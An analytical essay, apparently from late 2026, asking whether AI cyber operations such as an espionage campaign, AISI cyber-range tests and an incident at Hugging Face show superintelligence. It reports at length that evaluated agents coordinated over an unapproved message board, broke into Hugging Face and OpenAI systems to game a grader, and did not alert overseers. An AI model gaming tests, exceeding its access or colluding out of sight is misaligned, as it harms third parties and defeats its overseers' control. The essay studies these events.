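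METR's newer figures make the conclusion less certain. Staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the gain they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. That doubling would exceed 15% per point if the newer model scored less than about five points higher than Mythos 5. Anthropic's models gained roughly one point a month between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, and perhaps two a month more recently, so the gap could easily be more or less than five points.

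But the 12-fold figure comes from informal polls and interviews, and it is hard to take literally when the models improved only about twice as fast. Exaggeration may explain some of the difference, but some may be real, because researchers are only one input to progress. If they account for a third of research effort, making them 12 times as productive raises the total by a factor of the cube root of 12, or about 2.3, which is close to what METR found. If so, experiments and computing power were already limiting how much Anthropic gained from its AI, even though METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop further progress.

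Measurements at one moment cannot settle whether growth will run away, because the returns may rise or fall as AI improves. In *Import AI 458*, Clark predicts that AI systems will be able to design their own successors by December 2028. If he is right, the shortage of human researchers would no longer slow self-improvement. Runaway progress would then depend on how much the AI researchers could achieve with the chips they had and how quickly they could train each new model.

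## What autonomous AI cyber operations have done

Much of the evidence about self-improvement comes from AI companies' own research, but the events that coincided with talk of a singularity in 2026 were break-ins to computer networks. A bounded cyber operation is an intrusion that involves one kind of task, has a fixed aim and ends after a limited time.

"One kind of task" means that all the work is done to get into other people's computers and use what is there, even if that work includes programming, reading and planning. The aim is fixed if the operation pursues the same goal, such as copying a database, throughout, though the agent may choose its own steps. The operation ends when the agent reaches its aim, its budget runs out or somebody shuts it down. A program that kept spreading to new computers for years would not be bounded, and neither would an agent that stole one database and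 then set up a business of its own.

The definition of a bounded operation does not limit its autonomy or the harm it can do. Such an operation could run from start to finish without human direction, and one that disabled a hospital for a single night could kill patients.

### Misuse: espionage and attacks on governments

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a spying operation that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes "with high confidence" to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It broke into a few of them and took private data.

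Anthropic estimates that AI did 80–90% of the work in the hacking campaigns. People built the system that ran the agent and made perhaps four to six critical decisions in each campaign. If the estimate refers to working time, the same people could run five to ten times as many operations as they could by doing everything themselves. AI's large share of the work does not mean it had an equal share of the control, since people chose whom to spy on.

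The agent sometimes reported login details it had made up, or claimed to have found secrets that were actually public, so someone had to check its results. Anthropic regards such errors as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. At its busiest, the agent made thousands of requests, often several a second, a pace no human team could match. Anthropic had first written "thousands of requests per second" and corrected this the next day.

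This case is good evidence that AI can do most of the work in an attack on real organisations, but weaker evidence of how well it does that work, because most of the targets seem to have kept the attackers out. The figures also come from Anthropic alone, which could observe only the use of its own model.

In November 2026, several governments reported attacks that they linked to AI. On 19 November, the European Commission confirmed "an AI generated cyber campaign" that had made it temporarily shut down several applications, according to Help Net Security's *Canada warns public websites could go offline after detecting AI-enabled cyberattack* (2026). On 25 November, Canada's foreign ministry learned of a breach in its export permit system, which was offline until 28 November. After an attack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, officials took online welfare and pension services offline.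 The services were still unavailable on 1 December, but payments continued.

These attacks disrupted public services, but how much the AI did by itself is unclear. Martin (2026), in *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says*, notes that Prime Minister Andy Burnham did not say whether AI had helped human hackers or an AI agent had carried out the attack. Downing Street was more cautious and said only that the speed and nature of the attack suggested AI tools.

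The British government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*, the NCSC found that these attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but exploited no new weaknesses and gave attackers no abilities that ordinary criminals lacked. An AI-assisted operation can therefore do more harm than earlier ones even if the AI has no skill that people lack.

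### Measurement: simulated networks

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced AI, can measure an agent's abilities more precisely than investigators can after an attack. It builds cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that an agent tries to take over. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network of about 20 machines, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Taking it over requires 32 steps, and AISI estimates a human expert would need about 20 hours.

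In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish all 32 steps of "The Last Ones", succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three.

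Ten attempts are too few to show that the later version was twice as good. The earlier version's three successes out of ten are consistent with a true success rate of about 7% to 65%, and the later version's six with about 26% to 88%. But the later version also finished AISI's other range, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten attempts, which the earlier version had never done, so the improvement was probably real.

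Over a long chain of steps, a small gain in reliability can make a large difference. Suppose a model has the same chance q of completing each step and cannot recover from a failure:

P(all 32 steps) = q^32

A 30% chance of finishing then requires 96.3% reliability at each step, and a 60% chance requires 98.4%. These figures are rough, because real steps vary in difficulty and agents can often try again, but they show that a model can double its completion rate without becoming much better at any one step.

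AISI also estimates time horizons for cyber tasks, using shorter exercises that each test a particular skill. It estimates Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon at 16 minutes for an 80% success rate. In November 2025 AISI estimated that horizons were doubling every eight months, or growing 2.8-fold a year. By February 2026 its estimate of the doubling time was 4.7 months, or 5.9-fold growth a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than either trend predicted, and AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

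Other researchers have found similarly rapid growth in AI's offensive cyber capabilities. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, worked with ten professional security experts and estimated that these capabilities have doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. The firm found that Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex succeeded half the time at tasks that take experts about three hours.

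AISI's tests, like METR's, have become too easy for the best models. Only six of its exercises would take an expert eight hours or more, the longest would take 12 hours, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. Most of the human times are expert estimates, not measurements. AISI also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. This limit makes models easier to compare but understates what they could do with more tokens.

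### The December 2026 result

AISI built harder ranges after April, and on 1 December it published results from the hardest so far. "Zero Energy" simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the range has stronger security than "The Last Ones" and that its designers did not deliberately leave a way to break in. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the range took five months to design, build and secure, and that a model solved it the first time AISI used it.

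| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The run counts come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, and the times and costs come from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). An unrelated fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took just over five hours.

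These results are much more consistent than April's. Twelve successes in twelve runs imply, with 95% confidence, a true success rate of at least about 78% on this network, but repeating the same test cannot show how a model would do on a different one. AISI also saw new behavior, with the models forming hypotheses about unfamiliar problems, designing experiments to test them and building their own tools. This is evidence of a high level of ability in security research, and of more independence than following a known procedure would require.

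A setup error made the test easier than AISI intended by giving the models more access at the start. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards against helping with attacks. Nevertheless, it calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling". Larger budgets, better software around the model or a human guide might all improve them. Even if the results understate what the models could do on this network, they may overstate how easily the models would succeed on a real one.

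### How a range differs from a defended network

In a real company, security staff may notice an intruder and respond. Neither "The Last Ones" nor "Zero Energy" had human defenders, and AISI notes that its earlier ranges did not penalise a model for setting off alarms. A noisy attack that eventually works in such a range counts as much as a quiet one, even though it might fail within minutes in a defended network.

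*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) tested AI attackers in simulated networks with and without active defence. Without it, attackers succeeded 41–100% of the time, depending on the network. When AI agents were added as defenders, attackers succeeded 0–55% of the time. The strongest attacker tested was Claude Opus 4.6, so these figures may be too low for newer models. Defenders can use newer models too, so it is hard to know which side has gained more since.

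Simulated networks are also smaller and tidier than real ones. "Zero Energy" has no real users, no forgotten old equipment and none of the cloud services that most organisations depend on. A real network could be harder to attack, because cloud services may add protection, or easier, because old equipment and careless users create weaknesses.

*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models, concludes that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but did not successfully attack fully hardened targets. This does not contradict AISI's result, because "hardened" describes a range of protections and the two organisations used different targets.

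Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, takes a similar view of the December test. According to Help Net Security, he said it did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation or avoid a capable security team. But he thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks by themselves, given the security he commonly sees.

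### Accident: the Hugging Face incident

People told the agents what to attack in the espionage campaign and AISI's tests, but in July 2026 agents attacked Hugging Face without being told to. OpenAI was testing the cyber skills of several models, with reduced safeguards, on the ExploitGym benchmark. The agents gained unauthorised access to parts of OpenAI's own research systems and to those of Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says an unreleased research model, similar in size to GPT-5.6 Sol, was mainly responsible.

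The main events took place between 7 and 13 July. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work separately, communicated through a message board that OpenAI had not approved. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, they exchanged more than 70,000 messages, or nearly 60 per agent, and about 700 of the agents took part in the attack. The agents were active in Hugging Face's systems for about four and a half days. Hugging Face staff later reconstructed about 17,600 actions from the logs, an average of about 25 for each agent that took part.

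The agents broke in to get a better score on the test, but accounts differ somewhat on what they were looking for. Fortune (2026) reported in July that they were looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The later investigation by METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, concluded that the agents mainly wanted to understand how the program that marked their answers worked. Greenblatt says they spent several days working on ways to make that program accept cheating.

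The behaviour behind the Hugging Face break-in had appeared in OpenAI's research systems more than two months earlier, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, and the company later called the incident a failure of alignment as much as of security. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warnings. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, but OpenAI did not conclude that its agents had probably caused it until 20 July, a week after the main events had ended.

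When OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cut off the access the agents had used, Hugging Face had already done so, according to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. OpenAI also moved to contain the agents on its own systems and made its first public statement on 21 July.

The incident is strong evidence of autonomy, because the agents chose a real target and worked together for days without being told to do either. It is better documented than most break-ins, since METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment. But OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of 7–13 July (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026), so their findings provide little information about the months of warning signs. According to noze, 7% of the transcripts they examined were spoofed, which makes the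 agents' records less reliable evidence of what they did and why.

### What the cases share

The models' weights did not change in any of the three cases, because the spies were using Claude as customers, and AISI and OpenAI were evaluating models, not training them. Mythos Preview performed better in AISI's second round of tests only because AISI was testing a newer version from Anthropic.

The aim also came from a task that people had set. The spies chose their targets, and AISI told its agents which part of the network to take over. OpenAI's staff set the test that the agents were trying to pass, but did not choose Hugging Face as a target. The agents added a harmful intermediate goal of their own, which people had not foreseen or approved.

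Each operation ended. AISI's runs stopped when the agent succeeded or used up its budget. Over ten days, Anthropic banned the spies' accounts as it found them, and Hugging Face cut off the access that OpenAI's agents had used.

Stopping an operation may become harder as open-weight models improve. Anthropic could ban accounts because it controls access to Claude, but anyone can download an open-weight model (one whose weights are public) and run it on their own computers, and the developer cannot then withdraw it. AISI found that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the leading closed ones in cyber ability, and Haigh expects open models comparable to Astra during 2027. If attackers used such a model, they or the defenders of each network would have to end the operation.

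## Why a bounded cyber operation falls short of both thresholds

Most of the public argument about hacking and superintelligence concerns the Hugging Face incident, in which agents attacked a real company although nobody had told them to. Even if the break-in does not prove that the system was superintelligent, concluding that it was not requires evidence from outside the break-in.

### One domain and virtually all domains

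The argument from breadth is short:

1. A superintelligence greatly exceeds people in virtually all domains.
2. The break-in shows ability in one domain, computer security.
3. Therefore the break-in does not show that the system was a superintelligence.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and the first premise is Bostrom's definition. A critic could reply that the break-in took more than technical skill. Greenblatt reports that one agent coordinated much of the work that led up to the attack and, while it was active, sent about 10% of all the assignments on the agents' message board. Nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had at some point taken on work that came from this coordinator, directly or indirectly. This is a kind of management, but the coordinator was managing other AI agents that mostly had the same aim, so its success is weak evidence that it could run a hospital ward or settle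 a strike.

The models are also general. The same weights can explain a proof or draft a contract, so it would be wrong to call the system narrow because of one operation. The operation is then one sample of what the system can do, and Bayes' rule gives the weight that one sample deserves:

Odds afterwards = odds before × P(break-in if superintelligent) / P(break-in if not)

Suppose someone thought, before the break-in, that the system had a 1% chance of being superintelligent, and that a superintelligence would certainly succeed. The break-in would raise that chance to 91% if a lesser system would succeed 0.1% of the time, but only to about 1.2% if a lesser system would succeed 80% of the time.

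Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026), published the day after OpenAI's disclosure, argues that earlier tests had already led experts to expect this kind of attack from the best models once their safeguards were off. Even newer models fell short of Epoch AI's standard for an employee when they tried its office work. A system can therefore carry out the break-in and still be far from superintelligent.

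Evidence from other domains has to settle the matter, and a clear failure in a central domain, such as METR's low figures for using a computer by sight, is more informative than another successful intrusion. Successes in other domains count too. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) started from the incident and asked what similar agents would do if people deliberately gave them a problem worth solving. Its experiment succeeded where its writers' earlier tools had not. That result adds research as a second domain, but the support comes from the experiment and would be just as strong if the break-in had never happened.

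The incident itself suggests that the agents' abilities were uneven. According to Greenblatt, they worked out within hours how to produce answers that OpenAI's marking program would apparently have accepted. They held back because they wrongly believed the program would also check how they had obtained the answers, and their efforts to get around this nonexistent check led to the attack on Hugging Face. The agents had relied on a published description of the test, and a careful person might have made the same mistake. The mistake is therefore only mild evidence of poor judgment, but it hardly suggests judgment far beyond any human's.

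### What human teams can do

According to the argument from level, the break-in does not demonstrate superintelligence, because a superintelligence must be far more capable than people and human teams carry out comparable intrusions.

Specialists give good support for the premise about human teams. Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, says in Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* that the agent did not invent a wholly new method. He was struck that it combined several weaknesses and kept going into a live system. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* likewise describes the operator's speed and autonomy as the new elements. Human teams have also done more with less computing power. In 2020, hackers whom the American government linked to Russian intelligence got into at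 least nine federal agencies and went unnoticed for months.

There is some evidence against this conclusion. Epoch AI cites a test in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos built a more reliable attack on a web browser than the best previous human attempts. This is superhuman performance, but only on one task, and chess programs have been superhuman at one task for decades. Epoch AI's index of cyber abilities also puts Mythos and GPT-5.6 Sol far above the earlier trend. That jump is a reason to expect further surprises in cyber ability, but it does not show that either model outperforms every human team.

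A more serious weakness of the argument from level is that an observed act shows only the minimum ability of whoever performed it. When a grandmaster beats a beginner, any club player could find most of her moves, so someone who saw only that game could not tell how strong she was. Similarly, the agents may have used no more ability than Hugging Face's defences required.

Their failures show that these models had limits even in cyber operations, the field where they were most impressive. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the incident, never completed AISI's hardest simulated network, and Irregular found that the newer GPT-6 Astra did not successfully attack fully hardened targets. The unreleased model mainly responsible for the break-in may have been stronger than GPT-5.6 Sol, so these failures do not establish its limits.

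### The size of the operation

Genewein and colleagues propose a threshold of 100,000 person-years, or 200 million hours, of expert work. That is ten million times the roughly 20 hours AISI estimates an expert would need to take over "The Last Ones", its simulated company network.

The attack on Hugging Face was a much bigger job. According to Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the whole campaign lasted about four and a half days, but the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems only on 11 July, and the company cut off their access on 13 July. About 700 agents took part. Allowing each of them 72 hours is generous, because many of their runs ended on 12 July. If an hour of an agent's work equals an hour of an expert's, the total is:

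700 agents × 72 hours = 50,400 hours ≈ 25 person-years

That is about one four-thousandth of the threshold. The table shows how the result changes with other assumptions.

| Work counted | Expert-hours | Person-years | Share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| One takeover of "The Last Ones" | 20 | 0.01 | 1 in 10 million |
| 17,613 recorded actions, at one hour each | 17,613 | 9 | 1 in 11,000 |
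| 700 agents for 72 hours | 50,400 | 25 | 1 in 4,000 |
| All 1,200 agents on the message board for six days | 172,800 | 86 | 1 in 1,200 |
| 700 agents for 72 hours, each worth ten experts | 504,000 | 252 | 1 in 400 |

To reach the threshold in 72 hours, each of the 700 agents would have had to do about two years of expert work every hour.

All of these figures compare effort, not difficulty. Copying out telephone directories for 100,000 person-years would be no harder than copying them for a morning. Fermat's Last Theorem went unproved for more than 350 years, although mathematicians probably spent far less than 100,000 person-years on it. OpenAI could in principle reach 200 million agent-hours by running 2.8 million agents for three days, without making any of them more intelligent. The calculation shows that the break-in took little effort compared with the work a superintelligence would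 have to outdo, but not how hard the break-in was or what the same system could do with a harder problem.

A large gap also may not take long to close. If the length of task that agents can finish doubles every four months, which is close to recent estimates, a ten-million-fold gap would close in about 23 doublings, or a little under eight years. Ten years of one expert's time is a fairer comparison for a time horizon. That gap is only 1,000-fold, and would close in ten doublings, or three years and four months. Knowing that AI is far below the threshold is therefore not enough to predict when AI will get there.

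Neither calculation is a forecast. The trend could slow or speed up. It is also based mostly on software and security tasks, so an agent could reach the required length in those fields and still fail elsewhere. The gap in effort could close even without better models. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing power, which combines better chips, more spending and more efficient algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. At that rate it would grow 4,000-fold in about three years and seven months.

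### Whether the break-in was self-improvement

In the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026), Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter argue that an AI model's break-in at Hugging Face was not part of a singularity, partly because a singularity would require machines that improve themselves. The model's weights were the same afterwards, and it "learned nothing from what it did".

They are right about the weights, but the agents did learn as a group. They kept their findings on the message board, and later agents could start from those findings. Greenblatt describes an early agent that passed its research dossier to a newcomer, and concludes that the group reached milestones no agent could have reached alone. This learning was easy to undo. *Deviant Machines* (2026) recounts that OpenAI erased an earlier message board when it rebuilt the underlying service after an outage on 4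 July, and that the agents had to set up another on 8 July. The notes also helped the agents cheat on a test, whereas an intelligence explosion requires them to get better at designing AI.

However, AI can improve AI without a model changing its own weights. The loop could run through the laboratory, where AI systems help people build the next model. Riemer and Peter accept that models generate training data and write code for the systems around them, but stress that people start every round of training or engineering. This is true but matters less than they suggest, because a process that a person starts can then continue by itself, as a forest fire does.

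The behaviour behind the break-in was connected to training. *Deviant Machines* traces it to 12 May, when an agent in training left a note asking other agents for a missing file. Training changes a model's weights, so if it happened to reward cheating, later versions of the model would be more likely to cheat. But that would not make the model better at AI research, and might make it worse if people could no longer trust its results.

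If the loop depends on laboratory research, the evidence for it has to come from research data, such as METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. That estimate does not depend on the attack on Hugging Face. The break-in suggests that agents can run experiments and divide up a large project, which are useful skills in AI research, but measurements of the research itself show much more directly how useful those skills are.

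Riemer and Peter also object to the idea that machines could "surpass" people, because they see no single scale on which to rank both. Bostrom's definition does not need such a scale, and Riemer and Peter themselves compare machines with people domain by domain when they write that AI outperforms nearly everyone at drafting contracts but fails at things any child can do.

### Goals of its own

Brian Jackson, a research director at Info-Tech Research Group, gave Quiroz-Gutierrez a different reason for doubting that the singularity had arrived. His argument can be set out like this:

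1. In a singularity, AI escapes human control, sets its own goals and can sustain itself.
2. The agents escaped from their test environment, but they did not set their own goals and could not sustain themselves.
3. Therefore the incident was not the singularity.

Jackson is right that the agents could not sustain themselves. They depended on computers that OpenAI ran and paid for, and each agent stopped when its run ended. OpenAI was able to shut the models down.

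It is less clear whether the agents set their own goals. Woodward told Scientific American that the agent had done what it was asked and cheated to do it. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, thought "rogue" was a fair word in one sense, because the behaviour went far beyond what OpenAI intended, even if the model had no malicious goals of its own. The two descriptions are compatible, because people set the final goal of a good score and the agents chose the harmful steps towards it.

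Many of the agents knew that these steps were outside their assignment. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) quotes the reasoning of one of them: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Only a handful considered alerting OpenAI, and none did. *Deviant Machines* reports that some agents refused to join in, and that one called the attack "clearly unethical".

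Jackson's remark that AI setting its own goals "didn't happen at all" is a little too strong. The best evidence against it is that some agents risked failing their own tests to gather information for the others. OpenAI had told each agent to pass its own test, so these agents had replaced the goal they were given with a shared version of it. But the shared goal was still to pass the tests, and there is no sign that the agents had any lasting aim beyond that.

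His conditions are also a poor test of superintelligence. Neither Good's definition nor Bostrom's requires them, because both are about intellectual performance. A machine could meet either definition while relying on an engineer to keep the power on, and a stray cat sets its own goals and feeds itself without being superintelligent.

The same is true of most definitions of the singularity. Vinge's requires superhuman intelligence, and an intelligence explosion could happen in laboratories where people set every goal and paid for all the electricity. Jackson's conditions are better suited to judging whether people could stop an AI system that was acting against them. A system that could pay for its own computers and move between them would be much harder to stop, however intelligent it was.

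### Prediction and control

If the singularity is a point beyond which people can no longer predict or control events, the incident seems to fall short of it for a different reason. People could have foreseen an attack of this kind, they later worked out what had happened, and the attack ended, though each of these claims needs qualification.

Epoch AI makes a good case that the ability was foreseeable, though the exact details would have been hard to predict. There had also been a warning about behaviour when AISI accidentally gave a model an impossible cyber task and the model tried to get into the systems running the test. The agents in the Hugging Face incident often had impossible tasks too. But Epoch AI was writing after the event, and OpenAI, which had the most information, did not prepare for what happened. Someone who put the right evidence together could have foreseen the incident,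 but this does not show that anyone did.

Investigators were able to understand the attack afterwards, but only with the help of AI. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the company first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked its analysis of the attack, so it used an open-weight model on its own computers. The company did not yet know which model had powered the agents. The investigators from METR and Redwood Research had over a thousand very long transcripts, and they delegated much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. People still reached a clear account of what the agents did and, for the most part, why. A larger incident might leave them more dependent on AI systems whose summaries they could not check.

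OpenAI and Hugging Face were slow to bring the operation under control. Axios reports that a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on 27 June, and that staff traced it to agents using a message board but decided the evaluation did not need to stop. ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* reports that OpenAI later admitted early signs "could have triggered an earlier response". Hugging Face's security system linked the first signals of the attack but did not rate them serious enough to alert the staff on duty.

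The attack ended only partly because people stopped it. Many of the agents' runs were cut off early on 12 July, the day before Hugging Face closed their access, and METR's investigators do not know why. If those runs had lasted another week, Hugging Face's staff would have faced more agents for longer.

These delays are a reason to doubt that companies could control a more capable system, but they are not evidence of a singularity, because people often lose control of things that have no intelligence. In 1988, a student released the Morris worm, a program that spread to thousands of computers and that he could not call back. Vinge claimed that people would lose the ability to predict and control events because minds greater than theirs were shaping them. The missed warnings are enough to explain the loss of control at OpenAI and Hugging Face.

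### Why hacking is different from chess

The argument from breadth understates the importance of hacking by treating it as one domain among many, like chess. Unlike a chess program that wins a game, a system that breaks into computers may gain resources it can use elsewhere, such as processing power, money, private data or copies of other models, and each of these could help it do things it could not do before. For example, an agent could use stolen processing power to run more copies of itself, and one that stole its own weights could run where its developer could not switch it off.

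Turning access into ability still takes other skills. Training a frontier model needs thousands of specialised chips, according to Scher and colleagues, so an intruder trying to build a better version of itself would have to take over a large data centre and use it for a long time without anyone noticing the electricity use or the missing capacity. It would also have to be good at AI research. The agents at Hugging Face did none of this, since they were looking for clues about how OpenAI marked a test. Their break-in shows that a system can complete the first stage of such a plan, but not whether it could complete the rest.

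The argument that hacking is only one domain does not work against definitions based on outcomes. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues defines ASI as AI with enough superhuman cognitive ability that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Neither this definition nor the disempowerment clause in Sanders and Casar's bill requires breadth.

A better answer is that what the agents did falls far short of what these definitions describe. Hugging Face said publicly that the intruder had accessed several credentials and a limited set of internal datasets, and that the company had found no sign of changes to its public models. Nothing in that account suggests a system able to destroy or disempower humanity. But the damage, like the skill involved, gives only a lower limit on what the agents could do. They were not trying to do as much harm as they could, and one of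 them refused to delete or restart Hugging Face's systems because of the ethical risks, according to Axios.

The draft treaty deals with this uncertainty by shifting the burden of proof. If AI development exceeds the treaty's limits without authorisation, officials must assume that its aim is superintelligence. This rule governs how officials act under uncertainty and does not establish that any particular system is superintelligent.

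### Danger without superintelligence

A system can be dangerous without being superintelligent. Smallpox, which has no intelligence, killed hundreds of millions of people in the twentieth century. The harm an attacker does depends not only on its skill but also on its targets, its access, how often it tries and how well people defend themselves.

Numbers can make up for a lack of skill, as a simple formula shows:

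Expected break-ins = attempts × chance of success

Suppose a team of human experts attacks ten organisations a year and breaks into five. If AI agents succeed only 5% of the time but attack 1,000 organisations, they break into 50. The agents are much worse hackers than the experts, but they cause ten times as many break-ins. Developers can copy agents cheaply, so this kind of danger could grow even if the models stopped improving.

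Joshua Saxe, a co-founder of the start-up Abundant Security, told Scientific American that the testing was normal but that the models had become powerful enough that testing mistakes could reach real systems. He expected people to look back on the incident as an "inflection point in AI safety". Hobbhahn thought OpenAI was lucky that the victim was another AI company and not ordinary people. The same break-in at a hospital or a power company could have killed people even if the agents were no more intelligent. Anthropic and Meta later reported that their own systems had also gone rogue, according to ITPro.

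Riemer and Peter worry that talk of rogue agents and awakening machines excuses OpenAI's engineering, and they call the incident a gross failure of security governance. That is a fair description of the causes, but the models' abilities matter too, because a weaker model under the same poor security would probably have done nothing worse than fail the test.

### The definitions applied

The agents in the operation do meet one official definition of superintelligence. Executive Order 14434 applies the term "Super Intelligence" to any AI system, and the agents qualify as one because they made decisions in pursuit of a test score that people had asked for. The definition is so broad that Hugging Face's staff alarm system probably qualifies too.

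Noah Smith claims in Noahpinion that AI is already superintelligent, but he uses a looser definition, which the models might meet because of their other abilities. In the table, "not shown" means that the operation is too little evidence that the system or the event meets the definition.

| Definition | What it requires | The Hugging Face operation |
|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | Far surpasses every person at all intellectual activities | Not shown: one kind of activity |
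| Bostrom, 2014 | Greatly exceeds people in virtually all domains | Not shown: one domain |
| Chalmers, AI++ | Far above the most intelligent human | Not shown: human teams achieve comparable intrusions |
| Morris and colleagues, Level 5 | Better than all humans at a wide range of tasks | Not shown: too few kinds of task |
| Genewein and colleagues | Outperforms at least 10,000 experts working for ten years, in virtually all domains | Not shown: one domain, and about a four-thousandth of the effort |
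| Chojecki, AAI-5 | Beats expert panels in every family of tasks and keeps improving itself | Not shown: no such comparison, and no change to the weights |
| Future of Life Institute | Significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks | Not shown: one kind of task |
| Smith, 2026 | Broad competence, with some abilities far beyond any human's | Arguable, but from the models' other abilities |
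| Sanders–Casar comparison clause | Matches people across a broad range of tasks | Arguable, but from the models' other abilities |
| Sanders–Casar disempowerment clause | Can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity | Not shown: one skill that might contribute |
| Scher and colleagues, draft treaty | Can plan and carry out the destruction of humanity | Not shown: limited damage, which sets only a lower limit |
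| Executive Order 14434 | Makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for human objectives | Met, as a spam filter would meet it |
| Singularity as accelerating change (Kurzweil) | Technological change fast enough to transform human life irreversibly | Not shown: one event does not measure a rate |
| Singularity as a limit of prediction (Vinge) | Superhuman minds make the future unpredictable | Not shown: people could explain the attack, and it ended |
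| Singularity as an intelligence explosion | AI's own work makes AI improve faster and faster | Not shown: the evidence would have to come from AI research |
| Altman's "gentle singularity" | A gradual process with no stated threshold | Impossible to test |
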